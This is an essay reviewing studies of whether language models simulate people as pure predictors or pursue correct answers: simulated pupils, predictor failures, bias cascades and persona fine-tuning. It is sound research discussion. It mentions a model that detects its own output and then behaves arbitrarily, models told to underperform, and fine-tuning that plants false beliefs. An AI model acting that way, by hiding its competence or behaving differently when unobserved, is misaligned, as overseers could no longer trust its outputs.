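The log-loss argument implies that text sampled from a perfect predictor would contain each human error as often as real text does. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a model can predict text almost perfectly and still generate text unlike anything in its training data.

The post describes a hypothetical language model with an added token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a 1% probability at every step. Its loss on real text rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But in a generated text of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the token appears is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.99996. The model's behavior after that has no effect on its prediction loss, because real text never contains the token.

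The same arithmetic applies to a misconception. Suppose a real pupil never abandons a faulty method, but in each sentence the model gives a 2% probability that the pupil notices the error and uses the correct method from then on. This adds only about 0.02 to the loss per sentence, but after 50 sentences, 64% of the simulated pupils will have switched to the correct method (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

In another example, every text starts with a code that is easy to check against the next words but hard to produce. If the code didn't match, a model could tell that it was reading its own output, and from then on it could behave in any way without losing accuracy on real text. The post reports that models do get caught in repetitive loops over long outputs, though its author is not confident that this gap in training is the reason. The argument shows that prediction training permits such behaviour, but not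 that models favour correct answers when their output departs from human text.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two failures that even the best possible predictor would have when it acts in the world. Both occur because the model treats an action as evidence about who took it or what they knew, even when the model itself chose the action.

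One of these failures is called an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence. Suppose an expert trader knows whether a stock will rise and always profits. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not the expert's information, correctly learns that a profit follows whenever the expert buys. When it simulates the expert, it buys at random and still expects a profit. A simulated pupil could fail in the same way if the real pupils in the training text were looking at a diagram that the model never saw. The model learns that a pupil's statement "the angle is 40 degrees" is evidence about the diagram, so it treats the simulated pupil's guess as evidence too.

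The other failure is predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses an action as if a less competent player will make the later choices. In a game of three rounds, a player picks diamonds or hearts each time. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with hearts. A model that plays by predicting a winner's first move therefore chooses hearts two thirds of the time, although it would go on to win every time if it started with diamonds.

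The remedy in both cases is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches, where the demonstrators knew a code that the model couldn't fully learn. Retraining lowered a measure of the model's false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. In noughts and crosses, retraining raised the model's score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, but their measure of incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. They used small models and artificial data, so we don't know how large either effect is in a chatbot.

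Neither failure explains why a simulated novice is too accurate, because the simulated trader and card player do worse than the best agents they imitate. The kind of reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant would partly correct this, making the model better at simulating experts but not novices.

Deviations can also build up between simulated people. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player repeats their choice. If the second player sees that choice, a person copies it, while a model picks the opposite. People and models both still pick 1 half the time, but showing the choice changes the rate of successful coordination from 50% to 100% among people and to 0% among models.

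Researchers rebuilt 30 classic social experiments and asked models to forecast the direction of each effect, then to produce it by simulating the participants. The best model scored 0.847 at forecasting and 0.453 at simulating. Effects that depended on longer chains of causes were harder to reproduce, as we would expect if errors accumulate along the chain. Longer chains may be harder for other reasons, though, and a model can forecast a classic result from memory.

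### When a missing mistake points to the pursuit of correct answers

The evidence that a model is pursuing correct answers is strongest when it correctly forecasts an error, is told to make that error, and still gives the correct answer, even after being told that most of the group gets the question wrong. The forecast rules out ignorance of the error, and the instruction rules out a vague request. The last condition applies Hubinger's proposal to mistakes. A model that was predicting the group's answers should change its own if it treated that information as true. Drift and narrowing are also easier to rule out if the model gives only a short answer and researchers read its probabilities directly.

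None of these studies meets all four conditions. o1 stayed at 99% when told to do badly, but Senthil Kumar and colleagues didn't ask it to forecast errors or tell it how common they were. Jiang and colleagues' role-play results come closer. Their model could forecast a student's level, but when it played students taking the Brazilian exam, its accuracy rose by only 4 points from the weakest third of students to the strongest, even when it had each student's record. The real students' accuracy rose by 39 points.

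The Chinese results are evidence against explaining this as a tendency towards correct answers. The same model in the same role got half of the questions wrong, although its forecasting version answered 83% correctly. Some of those wrong answers may be marking failures, since the forecasting version also had rules about the form of its answers. Unless marking explains the difference, a model that tended towards correct answers would not have got so many wrong. Both sets of results would fit a model that has a fixed idea of how a student performs and hardly adjusts it to the particular student.

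Models also make many errors without being asked to. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on tasks in which people see connections that aren't there, and found the models about as prone to this as people, or more so, at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A model that pursued correct answers could still make these errors, but the result limits the claim that models in general lack human errors.

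*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note from April 2026, tests more directly how a model responds to information about its own character's mistakes. It uses documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false, such as a wrong fact about an enzyme. With the documents in its prompt, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't give the false answer itself. After fine-tuning on about 20,000 such documents, the model often gave the false answer, and more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. It adopted false beliefs much less when they could harm the user, for example by understating when a toxic gas can form.

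Putting the information in the prompt did not change the answers, as expected of a model pursuing correct answers, but training the model on the same information did, as expected of a predictor. The researchers conclude that the model is somewhat like a predictor but mostly behaves as Qwen3. They add that it may have treated "you are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents describe, which would produce the same answers without any prediction.

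### A habit or a goal

Someone could accept all four conditions and still object that the model gives correct answers only out of habit, because training has attached them to anything that looks like a maths question. If so, the behaviour should weaken as the request is reworded to look less like a question to an assistant. A model with correctness as a goal should keep giving correct answers after the rewording. If the researcher blocks one way of giving them, it should find another, such as having the character mention the answer in an aside.

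On present evidence, a habit of answering correctly is a more likely explanation than a goal of doing so. The same Qwen model that answered correctly as a pupil made the pupil's error after first writing a prediction of it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 74% to 27% when asked to review its performance. A goal of giving correct answers should be harder to override. o1's tendency to fix its own slips looks more goal-directed, because it reaches the right number by a different route. But developers train reasoning models to check their work, and a model that checks any sum it writes will do this whether or not it has a goal of making the character right.

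The results on harmful beliefs suggest that something in the model responds to consequences for the user. They don't fit a simple habit of accuracy, which should make a model resist harmless falsehoods as strongly as dangerous ones. Caring about the user is different from pursuing correct answers, since a model that cared would portray a pupil's mistake when the user needed one.

Researchers could test this by telling a model that a tutor is training on its answers, and that a correct answer from the simulated pupil would spoil the training. A model that aims to help should then make the error, while one that aims at correctness should still avoid it. If a model answers correctly only out of habit, its response should depend more on the format of the question than on the reason given. The researchers would also have to give the model a separate place to write, to see whether it passes on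 the right answer there. None of these studies ran such a test.

Fine-tuning provides weaker evidence. Do and colleagues trained models to hold on to a misconception, and the effect carried over to other problems. Training should be able to change a habit in this way, but enough training could also change a goal. It would be more informative to test the trained models in a format their training did not cover and see whether the correct answers return.
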